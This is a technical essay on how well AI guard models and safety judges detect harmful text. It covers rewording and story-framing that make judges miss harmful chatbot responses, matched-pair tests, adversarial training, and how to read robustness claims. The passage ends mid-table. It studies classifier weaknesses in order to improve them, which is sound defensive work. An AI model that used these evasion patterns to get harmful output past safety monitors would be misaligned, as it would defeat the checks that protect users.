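Testing with human labels avoids doubt about whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as news and as a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for all the bullet-point and story versions and 99% of the news versions.

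Bullet points made little difference to the four judges in the test, but stories made a large one.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed: originals | Stories | Harmless responses flagged: originals | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

With 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, each response is worth 2 percentage points. HarmBench's judge, a model built to score chatbot safety tests, missed 6 harmful responses in their original form and 18 as stories. At least 12 of the 44 it had caught were therefore false flips. There could have been more, since it may also have caught some stories whose originals it missed. The smaller differences are less reliable. WildGuard missed 5 more harmful responses as stories. If exactly five verdicts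 changed, chance alone would move all five in the same direction about 1 time in 16. On the stories, Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer harmful response and raised three more false alarms.

The first three judges became more lenient with stories, missing more harmful responses but flagging fewer harmless ones. A different threshold for stories might fix some of this but would not fix all of it, because HarmBench's judge made 25 errors on the stories and 17 on the originals.

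Eiras and colleagues also altered responses to mislead the judges without removing the harmful content. In the worst case, a judge missed every harmful response.

### Judges compared with human labels

HarmBench's judge was 83% accurate on the original responses in that test. It did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on responses from four open language models. The models had received 100 harmful requests, some worded plainly and some used in attempts to overcome the models' refusals.

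People labelled only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. They rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or above as harmful. Of the 6,642 labelled responses, 1,437 (22%) were harmful, so most of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.)

The researchers then took a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the requests were worded plainly, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. The researchers calculated the AUROC of another judge, JailJudge. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and guessing gives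 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on how the requests had been made.

How the sample was selected explains part of the difference from 83%. StrongREJECT had misjudged every harmless response in it, so obvious refusals, which most judges would get right, were largely absent. Some of the harmless responses were indirect refusals, which seem to engage with the request but redirect or leave things out. These are hard to distinguish from partial compliance with caveats, which counts as harmful. The results therefore describe the judges' accuracy on hard cases, not on all responses. They also can't be used to estimate how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the ones it passed.

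Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. For at least three of the four judges, accuracy was 30% or less on responses that the other three all got wrong, well below their overall accuracy. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

These responses are not edited versions of one another, so the study doesn't measure missed changes. But false alarms on indirect refusals would be expected from judges that react to a response's subject and form and give too little weight to whether it actually helps. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) provides similar evidence. At least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts in its collection were safe, and no more than half of the responses flagged by existing guard models were harmful. However, a single LLM judge labeled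 the responses, so some of the apparent false alarms may be the judge's own errors.

### Harmless texts that sound harmful

Many developers test for false alarms with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts, such as "how to kill a Python process?", that use alarming words. Current guard models usually do well on it. For example, the guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts. OR-Bench is a similar collection. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of its 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 1.4% of ordinary harmless prompts, so alarming content made only a small difference.

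Other studies give only an F1 score, which is harder to interpret. On responses to XSTest prompts, *RealGuard* (2026) lists F1 scores of 90.4 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 94.7 for WildGuard, and *HaloGuard 2.0* gives 86.3 for ShieldGemma 9B. F1 combines the correctly flagged texts (TP), the false alarms (FP) and the missed harmful texts (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

An F1 score doesn't show whether a guard model tends to miss harmful responses or wrongly flag harmless ones. On a test with 100 harmful responses, a model that catches all of them but also flags 22 harmless responses has an F1 of about 90%, and so does a model that catches 82 and flags no harmless ones.

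Harder tests reveal larger problems. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. The 1,712 harmful prompts included some with misspellings and some that gave a respectable reason for the request. Of the 536 harmless prompts, 236 were ordinary instructions with one or two words replaced by violent or criminal-sounding ones.

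Llama Guard's AUROC fell from 1.000 on ordinary prompts to 0.811 on reworded ones. At a threshold that flagged about 5% of the harmless reworded prompts, it caught only about 40% of the harmful ones. Because the rewording preserved the true labels, this is evidence that rewording can make the model both miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. It also shows that the model's near-perfect performance on ordinary prompts depended partly on surface wording.

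### Matched pairs

The harmless prompts in XSTest differ from harmful ones in subject as well as purpose. Killing a computer process has nothing to do with violence, so a classifier can pass the test by recognising the subject. Two requests about the same dangerous subject are harder to distinguish, such as one to deploy malware and one to analyse it after an attack.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, compared 450 such pairs. The test used probes rather than guard models. Probes are simple classifiers that compute a score from a language model's internal values. Schwarz trained one probe for each of five language models, using 100 harmful and 100 ordinary harmless requests, and set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful requests in a similar sample.

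On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of their harmless counterparts. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. All five probes blocked few of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem.

In 83% to 93% of the pairs, the probes scored the harmful request higher than its twin. But scores also varied from pair to pair, so no single threshold could separate the two groups. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. More complex probes trained on the same ordinary examples raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

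These pairs resemble contrast pairs, although the two requests can differ by more than a small edit. The worst probe gave both requests the same verdict in nearly every pair, which counts as a missed change. Classifiers that used only the words of the requests also did much worse on the pairs, so the problem is not limited to probes. It is unknown whether Llama Guard or ShieldGemma would do as badly. Their developers trained them on far more varied data, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on harmful prompts paired with harmless ones on the same subject.

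Sometimes the text is not enough to determine the true label. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 24 cases in which a change in circumstances made a normally harmless action dangerous. Llama Guard 4 caught none of them, but it received only a description of the action, which was the same whether the action was harmless or dangerous. No classifier could have distinguished the two from that input, so the fault lies in what the system gives the guard model, not in the model's learned boundary.

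#### Both errors on one model

No study appears to have measured both missed changes and false flips on one guard model. The closest is *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which tested four general-purpose language models on HateCheck in September 2026. It gave the models written instructions to classify hate speech and formed 600 label-changing and 1,446 label-preserving pairs from HateCheck's texts.

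All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts) of 95% to 97%. Each model got both texts in a pair right about as often as its accuracy on the separate texts would predict if errors were independent, with a difference of at most 0.8 percentage points. If the paired texts were about as easy as the rest, a model that got one text right would get the other wrong only about 4% of the time. This is much better than the systems of 2020 did, though these models, like GPT-3.5, may have seen HateCheck's sentences in training.

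False flips remained when only the name of the group changed. Hy4 Preview gave inconsistent verdicts on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on 0.9%. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For example, it passed "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about each of the other groups. In 22 of 30 such templates, its explanation described the remark about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited a protected group in at least one other version. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which explicitly covers sex, did not remove the difference.

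The evidence on Llama Guard 3 comes from separate studies. Paraphrases change its verdicts on responses, and misleading wording greatly weakens its ability to rank prompts, but neither result gives its rate of missed changes. The false-alarm figures cannot supply that rate because they come from other texts and sometimes other thresholds. For a direct comparison, a study would start with texts that the guard model classifies correctly, make label-preserving and label-changing edits to each one, have people check the new labels, and score every version at the same threshold.

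## Training experiments: what happens to one error when the other is reduced

In before-and-after comparisons on other kinds of classifier, researchers train a classifier to make fewer false flips and then count its missed changes, or train it on label-changing edits and then measure its other errors. In the early experiments, first on images and then on text, reducing false flips increased missed changes. Some later experiments reduced both errors at once, so the result depends heavily on which edits the classifier learns from.

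### Handwritten digits that become other digits

The usual way to reduce false flips is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image with its original label. That label is still right only if the change is too small to alter what the image shows. For the MNIST digits, researchers often let each pixel change by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

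Tramèr and colleagues tested whether people would still see the same digit after changes of this size. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks that withstand large changes.

The researchers first needed altered digits that stayed within the limit but looked like other digits. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) had developed a method for this in an earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Their program compares a digit, such as an 8, with training images of other digits, shifting and rotating each one slightly to get the best match. It then changes the 8 to look more like the closest image, perhaps a 3. If the limit is on the number of changed pixels, the program groups the differences between the two images into clusters and copies only some of them. Half of the successful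 alterations of this kind changed 25 or fewer of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them altered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit. The labels were reliable, since everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

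| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | program | 55% |
| ε = 0.3 | program | 21% |
| ε = 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4 | program | 37% |
| ε = 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Finally, the researchers gave the successful alterations to several networks. Every network built to resist small changes agreed with the new human labels less often than an ordinary network did. On the program's alterations at ε = 0.3, the ordinary network correctly classified about 33% of the digits, while a network adversarially trained at the same limit classified none correctly. Judging from the percentages, this group had only 21 digits, but the ordering was the same in the larger groups. At ε = 0.4, the ordinary network scored 51%, and Binary-ABS, another classifier designed for robustness, scored 8%.

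For one of the networks, by Zhang and colleagues, a proof shows that it labels 87% of the test digits correctly and that no change within ε = 0.4 can alter those labels. But its labels matched people's on only 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand within that limit, and on 63% of the 100 digits altered by the program.

A network that always gave the original label would get the same two scores, because people saw a new digit in 88% of the hand-made images and 37% of the program's. This network nearly did that, giving the original label to 96% of the program's images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same for changes within the limit. If such a change turns a certified digit into a different one, the network will keep the old label, which is now wrong.

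### Why the limit is only part of the explanation

This is the problem of distance-oracle misalignment described earlier, in which a limit on distance fails to separate harmless edits from label-changing ones. Smaller limits did not solve it when Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with limits from 0 to 0.4. The number of missed changes rose with the limit, but even networks trained with limits below 0.1 missed more changes than the ordinary network.

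A network trained at ε = 0.2, for instance, missed more of the changes made at 0.3 and 0.4 than the ordinary network did. Its training didn't require it to ignore changes that large, so the training must have also affected how it classifies changes beyond 0.2. Protection against false flips doesn't extend in the same way, since a network trained at 0.3 is easy to fool at 0.4.

A likely explanation is that training shifts weight towards features that noise can't easily disturb, as in the account with two separate causes. One such feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. It predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and small changes in brightness barely affect it, but it doesn't show where the strokes are.

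Jacobsen and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose a classifier first converts every pixel with brightness below 0.5 to black and every pixel above 0.5 to white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so small changes rarely affect the converted image. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a brightness of 0.4, the conversion removes those strokes. The rest of the classifier then receives the same image as before, so it cannot detect the change, however well it recognises digits.

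Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by rotating and shifting the digits slightly during training, before adding the adversarial noise. These changes don't affect which digit an image shows, but they disrupt features that depend on exact position. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits on the noise still did worse than the ordinary network.

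### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text, using synonyms for label-preserving edits and antonyms for label-changing ones. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on two tasks. In MNLI, the model classifies one sentence as implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. In QQP, it classifies pairs of questions from the website Quora as duplicates or not.

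The synonym attack searches for false flips by replacing words in order of their effect on the classifier's prediction. Each replacement must be the same part of speech and keep the sentence's meaning similar. The antonym attack replaces a single word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. The researchers tried it only on examples where an antonym was likely to change the true label, so they excluded non-duplicate question pairs and sentence pairs with neither entailment nor contradiction.

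The experiments compared ordinary training with two methods for reducing false flips. SAFER replaces random words with synonyms throughout training. A2T, a form of adversarial training, looks for synonyms that fool the model and trains on those. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, with synonyms first and antonyms second. Its last row is for a method that trains on both kinds of edit.

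| Training | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, QQP | RoBERTa, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 / 57.5 | 30.9 / 55.9 | 21.2 / 44.9 | 18.9 / 40.5 |
| SAFER | 10.6 / 63.3 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 4.9 / 46.1 |
| A2T | 21.7 / 56.5 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 13.0 / 42.4 |
| Balanced (triplet) | 25.7 / 34.3 | 27.5 / 33.0 | 15.7 / 16.2 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER produced a trade-off in all four cases. The synonym attack's success rate fell by 14 to 26 percentage points, and the antonym attack's rose by 5 to 11. The gap between the two rates widened further with smaller training batches. The researchers suggest that the model was overfitting to the synonym edits.

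A2T had a different result. On MNLI, the antonym attack's success rate stayed about the same, with a change of one point in each direction. On QQP, it fell by 8.7 points against BERT and rose by 1.9 points against RoBERTa. The paper doesn't report how much A2T's results varied between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

So a classifier can make fewer false flips without missing more changes. But A2T removed only about 30% to 40% of the synonym attack's successes, while SAFER removed about 70% to 80%. A2T may have avoided the trade-off because it stopped sooner or because it trained on a better choice of edits, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

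#### What the attacks count

The antonym attack sometimes counts as a success when the model was right to keep its verdict. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that praises the weather and then suggests going out to have fun. Changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether the sentence implies that people should do something outdoors, so the verdict should stay the same. The 57.5% for ordinary BERT is therefore probably too high. This problem is less likely to explain the rise under SAFER, because the attack used the same list of antonyms on every model.

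The synonyms may also be unreliable. The researchers counted two words as synonyms if their GloVe word vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, and opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" often appear in similar contexts. If some opposites got onto the list, SAFER trained the model to ignore the difference between them, and part of the trade-off comes from the bad list.

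The trade-off was less consistent for negation, the edit in the threat example. Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation in a sentence and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. With SAFER, this attack succeeded more often on QQP, but there was no significant trade-off on MNLI.

They also tried a toxicity classifier, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and adding or removing toxic words to change the correct label. Adding toxic words to a harmless comment left the classifier's verdict unchanged almost 100% of the time, which is alarming. They left this test out of their results because such a high success rate left no trade-off to explore, so their evidence of a trade-off comes entirely from tasks unrelated to harm.

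### Training on both kinds of edit

Chen and colleagues propose Balanced Adversarial Training, which uses synonyms and antonyms together. A classifier turns a text into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and computes its verdict from those numbers. The method moves a text's representation closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its antonym version.

Let x be the original text, x_s the version with synonyms and x_a the version with an antonym. The distance d between two representations ranges from 0 to 1. The pairwise version of the method adds this term to the ordinary training error:

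α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

The first part is a penalty for any distance between the text and its synonym version. The second is a penalty for an antonym version closer than the margin m, and the weights α and β set how much each part counts. The triplet version instead compares the two distances, with a weight of λ:

λ max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

This penalty disappears once the antonym version is further away than the synonym version by at least m. Suppose m is 0.4, the synonym version is 0.1 away, and the antonym version is 0.6 away. The triplet penalty is zero, because 0.1 + 0.4 is less than 0.6. The pairwise penalty is still 0.1α, so training with it continues to pull the synonym version closer. In the experiments, the pairwise margin was 1, the largest possible distance, so training with the pairwise penalty never stopped pushing the antonym version away.

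The triplet and pairwise versions both made antonym and synonym attacks less successful than ordinary training did, for both models on both tasks. For BERT on MNLI, triplet training reduced antonym success from 57.5% to 34.3% and synonym success from 36.6% to 25.7%. Accuracy on ordinary examples was 84.7%, compared with 84.0% before. On QQP, antonym success fell by roughly two thirds. The pairwise version usually reduced antonym success somewhat less, to 35.5% for BERT on MNLI.

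But SAFER was still much better against the synonym attack, with 10.6% in the same setting. The two goals also still conflicted somewhat, since giving more weight to the synonym part of the pairwise penalty made the antonym attack more successful, and giving more weight to the antonym part made the synonym attack slightly more successful.

The antonyms used for training and testing came from the same dictionary, WordNet. A model could therefore do well by changing its prediction whenever a word is replaced with its WordNet antonym, even when the prediction should stay the same, as in the weather example. The synonym attack would not find these false flips, and they would count as correct under the antonym attack. The experiment shows that one method can lower both attack success rates, but it's less clear how much the method reduces the two underlying errors.

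### Training a hate speech classifier on HateCheck

HateCheck has hundreds of examples of both kinds of edit, so it seems an obvious source of training data for hate speech classifiers. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, tried this with BERT. They trained it first on one of the two collections of Twitter posts that the HateCheck researchers had used, then on half of the HateCheck texts. To see what the model had learned in general, they repeated the second step many times, leaving something out each time.

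- When they left out one of the 29 tests, such as negated praise, the model could still learn from related tests, such as negated hate.
- When they left out one of the seven groups, the model could learn from the same sentences about other groups.
- HateCheck also sorts its tests into 11 classes. When they left out a whole class, such as negation, the model saw no tests of that kind.

Accuracy improved significantly on single tests and groups that the model had not seen. On whole classes of unseen tests, it fell slightly, but not significantly. So training on one negation test seems to help with another, but training on slurs and threats doesn't help with negation. A developer who trains on a list of known edits probably won't see much improvement on a new kind.

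The model also became worse at classifying ordinary posts. Luz de Araujo and Roth looked at the posts where its predictions had changed most, and some of the reasons were easy to see. One harmless tweet, written with a space between every letter, asked for a scholarship. Before the extra training, the model gave it a 98.5% probability of being harmless, and afterwards only 1.4%.

All the misspelt and spaced-out texts in HateCheck are hateful, so a model trained on them also learns to treat unusual spelling as a sign of hate. The model would probably have labelled the tweet "harmless" in normal spelling. If so, spacing out the letters caused a new false flip, from "harmless" to "hateful". Before this training, spacing flipped some verdicts in the opposite direction.

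Some of the changes were improvements. The model correctly raised the probability that a tweet calling men disgusting was hateful from 21% to 98%, even though HateCheck has no tests about men. It also began to recognise a misspelt slur.

A fairly simple remedy for the spacing problem is to include harmless texts with the same misspellings in the training data. Luz de Araujo and Roth similarly suggest training on tests that require the same verdict before and after a text is changed, whatever its original label.

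### Counterfactually edited training data

Researchers can also train classifiers on contrast pairs, and they usually call the edited texts counterfactually augmented data when they do. If the coverage argument is right, adding these pairs to the training data should reduce missed changes.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained one BERT hate speech classifier on original texts only and another on about half original and half edited texts. They tested both on HateCheck and on tweets that mention a group, some hateful and some not. Neither test set included the edited versions of the training texts.

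| Test | Training texts | Hate missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | original only | 35% | 24% |
| HateCheck | half edited | 13% | 8% |
| Tweets that mention a group | original only | 44% | 36% |
| Tweets that mention a group | half edited | 24% | 43% |

Training on the edited texts reduced both missed hate and false alarms on HateCheck by more than half. Moving the threshold would have reduced one only by increasing the other, so the boundary itself had improved. The model trained on edited texts correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the other model had flagged. However, Vidgen, whose team collected the training texts, also helped design HateCheck, so the test may have been unusually similar to the training data.

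On real tweets, the model again missed less hate but raised more false alarms. In a similar experiment on sexism in tweets containing gendered words, training on edited data cut missed sexism from 64% to 33% but increased false alarms from 16% to 37%.

#### Which words the editors change

Sen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the way people edit. The easiest way to remove hate from a sentence is often to change the words most closely tied to the hate, including the name of the group. If an editor turns "I hate immigrants" into "I hate Mondays", only the last word changes, so the classifier learns from the pair that "immigrants" makes the sentence hateful. It may then be more likely to flag "My parents were immigrants".

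Adding "don't" to the same sentence has a different effect, because the group's name is now in both the hateful and the harmless version. The classifier can't tell the texts in a contrast pair apart by the words they share, so training on the pair makes it rely more on whatever differs. If the editors always change the same kind of word, the classifier can come to depend on that kind of word, much as the invented scorer relied on one hateful phrase.

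Sen and colleagues tested this by training one model on edits to words directly connected with hate or sexism (such as identity terms), another on more general edits (such as inserting a negation), and a third on an equal mixture of the two. On HateCheck, the model trained only on the first kind had the highest false alarm rate for both hate speech and sexism. For hate speech, the model trained on the mixture had a lower rate with no loss in overall score. Edited texts made up only 20% of these models' training data because there were too few to make up half.

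The reverse problem can also occur. *HaloGuard 1.0* cites earlier work by Kaushik and colleagues in which classifiers trained only on original texts failed on the edited versions, and those trained only on edited versions failed on the originals. Training on either half of the pairs alone can teach a classifier misleading cues.

### HaloGuard's paired prompts

HaloGuard applies the same idea to guard models on a much larger scale. Astroware AI released the first version in July 2026, with about 1.26 million synthetic training prompts in 46 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0*, the company's own report, describes a written policy that divides harmful requests into narrow subcategories. For each subcategory, a language model generates a harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary.

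For example, the policy on arson lists words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point" that also appear in legitimate questions about fire investigation. The harmless twins use these words for legal, historical, clinical or other legitimate purposes. Because "accelerant" appears in prompts with both labels, the classifier can't rely on it. Unlike the prompts in a contrast pair, a harmless twin may differ from its harmful counterpart in many words.

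The company uses the same approach for label-preserving edits. Attackers disguise requests with role-play, unusual spacing, code blocks and text encodings, and the company applies these edits to both harmful and harmless prompts. The HateCheck training data lacked this balance. If unusual spacing is as common in harmless prompts as in harmful ones, it carries no information about the label.

An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm because its developer had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with almost complete confidence. The developer then translated the matching harmless prompts too.

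That helped only partly. In the company's own multilingual evaluation, the smaller of its two models still wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The company blames thin coverage of the affected languages, which arose because many translations of harmful prompts failed or were refused.

#### How much the pairs contributed

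The company reports an average F1 score of 90.9% for the smaller model on seven public prompt benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best other open guard model it tested. The smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The report's figures for the larger model are inconsistent. In one table it missed 7.7% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless ones, but in another the figures are 9.6% and 3.5%.

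These results don't show how much the pairs helped. The main text compares HaloGuard with other guard models, not with a version trained without pairs, and HaloGuard also differs from them in its base model, policy and amount of data. Its two largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and the company had based the style of its own prompts on the training sections of both collections. At least one competitor, WildGuard, had also been trained on its own collection.

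The company's review of the errors also calls for some caution, because a model trained on its developer's policy will naturally look better when the developer also uses that policy to settle disputed cases. Staff or systems applying HaloGuard's policy judged 731 of 1,420 errors to be mistakes in the benchmarks. Correcting these would reduce the smaller model's missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some benchmark labels are certainly questionable, such as one that treats a request for a joke about men as harmful.

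The benchmarks also do not keep paired prompts together. To measure missed changes, the company could test the model on pairs withheld from training. Its method already keeps both prompts in a pair, along with all their translations and disguised versions, in the same section of the data, so the model would not have seen any version of a test pair during training.

### Whether the trade-off is forced

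A perfect classifier would make neither error, so the definitions don't force a trade-off. A trade-off becomes unavoidable when a developer requires the same label for every edit within some distance, but people would label some of those edits differently. This was the case for the certified digit classifier.

Jacobsen and colleagues give an example of a single flaw that causes both errors and could be fixed without a trade-off. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on from its distance to the centre, but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates when calculating that distance. It still classifies nearly 100% of ordinary test points correctly.

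Suppose the classifier labels a point "outer" when its measured distance is above 1.15. A point on the outer sphere can move along the sphere until much of its distance is in the ignored coordinates. Its measured distance then falls below 1.15, which causes a false flip. A point on the inner sphere can move to the outer sphere by changing only the ignored coordinates. Its measured distance stays the same, so this is a missed change. Using all 500 coordinates would prevent both errors.

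The text experiments suggest that real classifiers have flaws of this kind, and so can still improve on both errors. Edited training data reduced both missed hate and false alarms on HateCheck, and Balanced Adversarial Training made both of its attacks less successful. The clearest trade-offs came from methods that trained only on edits assumed to preserve the label. A classifier can do well in such training by responding less to all changes in the text, because it sees no edits that change the label. Training guard models to give paraphrases consistent scores had a similar weakness. Some models changed their labels less often between paraphrases partly because they leaned towards calling everything safe.

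But choosing correctly labeled edits may not remove all of the trade-off. Digit classifiers trained with very small limits still missed more changes, though the limits were probably too small to turn one digit into another. SAFER made negation attacks on QQP more successful even though it doesn't train on negation. In both cases, learning to ignore one kind of edit seems to have made the classifier less responsive to others. The choice of edits explains much of the trade-off, and the rest probably comes from features the classifier uses for more than one purpose.

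The answer is less certain for harm classifiers because these experiments measured false alarms and missed harm on whole collections of texts. A rise in false alarms, such as the one on tweets that mention a group, could come from false flips, missed changes or texts that the classifier had always got wrong.

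## How to read a claim that a classifier is robust

Developers often support a claim of robustness with one percentage, such as a low attack success rate. This is the share of correctly classified texts for which a search finds an edit that makes the classifier wrong. The percentage can be accurate and still leave out most of what a reader needs to know:

- Which edits did the testers allow?
- Who checked that the edits preserved the true label?
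- Did the testers sample edits at random, or search for ones that fool the classifier?
- Which texts does the percentage count?
- Did the testers try any label-changing edits?

If a robustness test has no edits that change the correct label, a useless classifier can get a perfect score. A classifier that flags everything never changes its answer when it shouldn't, but it misses every edit that makes a harmful text harmless. The certified digit classifier came close to this failure on altered digits, as did the guard models that became consistent by leaning towards "safe".

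### How often the edits keep the label

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It is a well-known program that replaces words with similar ones until the classifier's prediction changes. They claimed that its edits preserve a text's meaning and the class people would assign to it.

The claim that TextFooler's edits preserve meaning has not held up well. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the edits preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and another program's averaged 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. They point out that earlier surveys often asked how "similar" two texts were, and people may call two passages similar because they share nearly all their words. With stricter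 limits on the edits, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

Limits that strict also exclude some edits that people accept, according to Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Yet their own estimate is even harsher, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four programs don't preserve meaning. People rated only single replacements, and the researchers calculated the figures for whole attacks by assuming that each replacement's acceptability is independent of the others, which they acknowledge is false. For TextFooler, 24% of replacements shown in context scored above "somewhat agree", so under this assumption the chance that three replacements are all acceptable is 0.24³, or about 1.4%.

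Some bad replacements occur because attack programs that use WordNet ignore which sense a word has in the sentence, even though WordNet groups synonyms by sense (Chiang, 2022, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*). The earlier replacement of "race" with "competition" is an error of this kind.

However, an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its label. A comment that calls someone an imbecile is still toxic if "knucklehead" replaces "imbecile". When researchers ask people for the label, they usually find that most edits preserve it. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people judge whether reviews were positive or negative. People gave the original label to 71.9% of the edited reviews and 88.8% of the unedited ones, so the edits did not cause all of the disagreement. The rate depended heavily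 on which program made the edits. For four of the nine programs, including TextFooler at 85.9%, it did not differ significantly from the rate for unedited reviews. For two others it was 55.4%, little better than guessing.

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for toxic comments. In *TaeBench*, they used 25 attack methods to produce about 940,000 edited comments that fooled a classifier. People judged that 88.5% of a sample were still toxic.

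Recent figures are higher, partly because researchers discarded unreliable edits. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) had an annotator check 30 rewritten claims for each of 23 persuasion techniques, then dropped the eight techniques that preserved the label 80% of the time or less. The remaining 15 preserved it 90.2% of the time. In *EST-PRM* (2026), three annotators checked edited solutions to math problems. Padding a solution with extra steps, which is easy to get right because it doesn't replace anything, left the final answer unchanged in 99.2% of cases.

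#### Why a search finds the bad edits

Even if few edits change the true label, an adversarial search tends to pick them, because it keeps edits that change the classifier's prediction. A good classifier changes its prediction when the true label changes.

Suppose a program tries 1,000 edits, of which 50 reverse the true label. The classifier correctly changes its prediction on 45 of these and wrongly changes it on 19 of the other 950. The program counts all 64 changes as successes, but the classifier was right in 45 of them, or 70%. A better classifier would make fewer wrong changes, so correct predictions would make up an even larger share of the reported successes.

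Zhu and colleagues report an attack that changed "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" to "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" The classifier called the second sentence benign, and this counted as a successful attack even though the edit had changed the meaning. People therefore need to check the successful edits, not just a random sample of all the edits the program tried.

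Automatic checks are a poor substitute for manually checking whether an edit preserves meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that only 11% of the edited texts kept their meaning when scored manually, far below the automatic score. One edit changed "professional athlete" to "professional maid". The automatic measure compares the original and edited texts sentence by sentence and averages the results. The texts had about six sentences each, so if one sentence scores 0 and the other five score 1, the average is still 0.83.

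### Separate scores and joint scores

A developer who tests both kinds of edit may report a separate score for each. Suppose a test contains 100 triples, each with a harmful text, a paraphrase that is still harmful, and an edited version that is harmless. The classifier gets all 100 originals, 85 of the paraphrases, and 80 of the harmless edits right, so it makes 15 false flips and 20 missed changes.

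These scores don't determine how many triples it got wholly right. If no triple contains both kinds of error, 35 triples contain an error and 65 are wholly right. If every false flip occurs in a triple that also has a missed change, only 20 contain an error and 80 are wholly right.

| How the errors fall | Only the paraphrase wrong | Only the harmless edit wrong | Both wrong | Wholly right |
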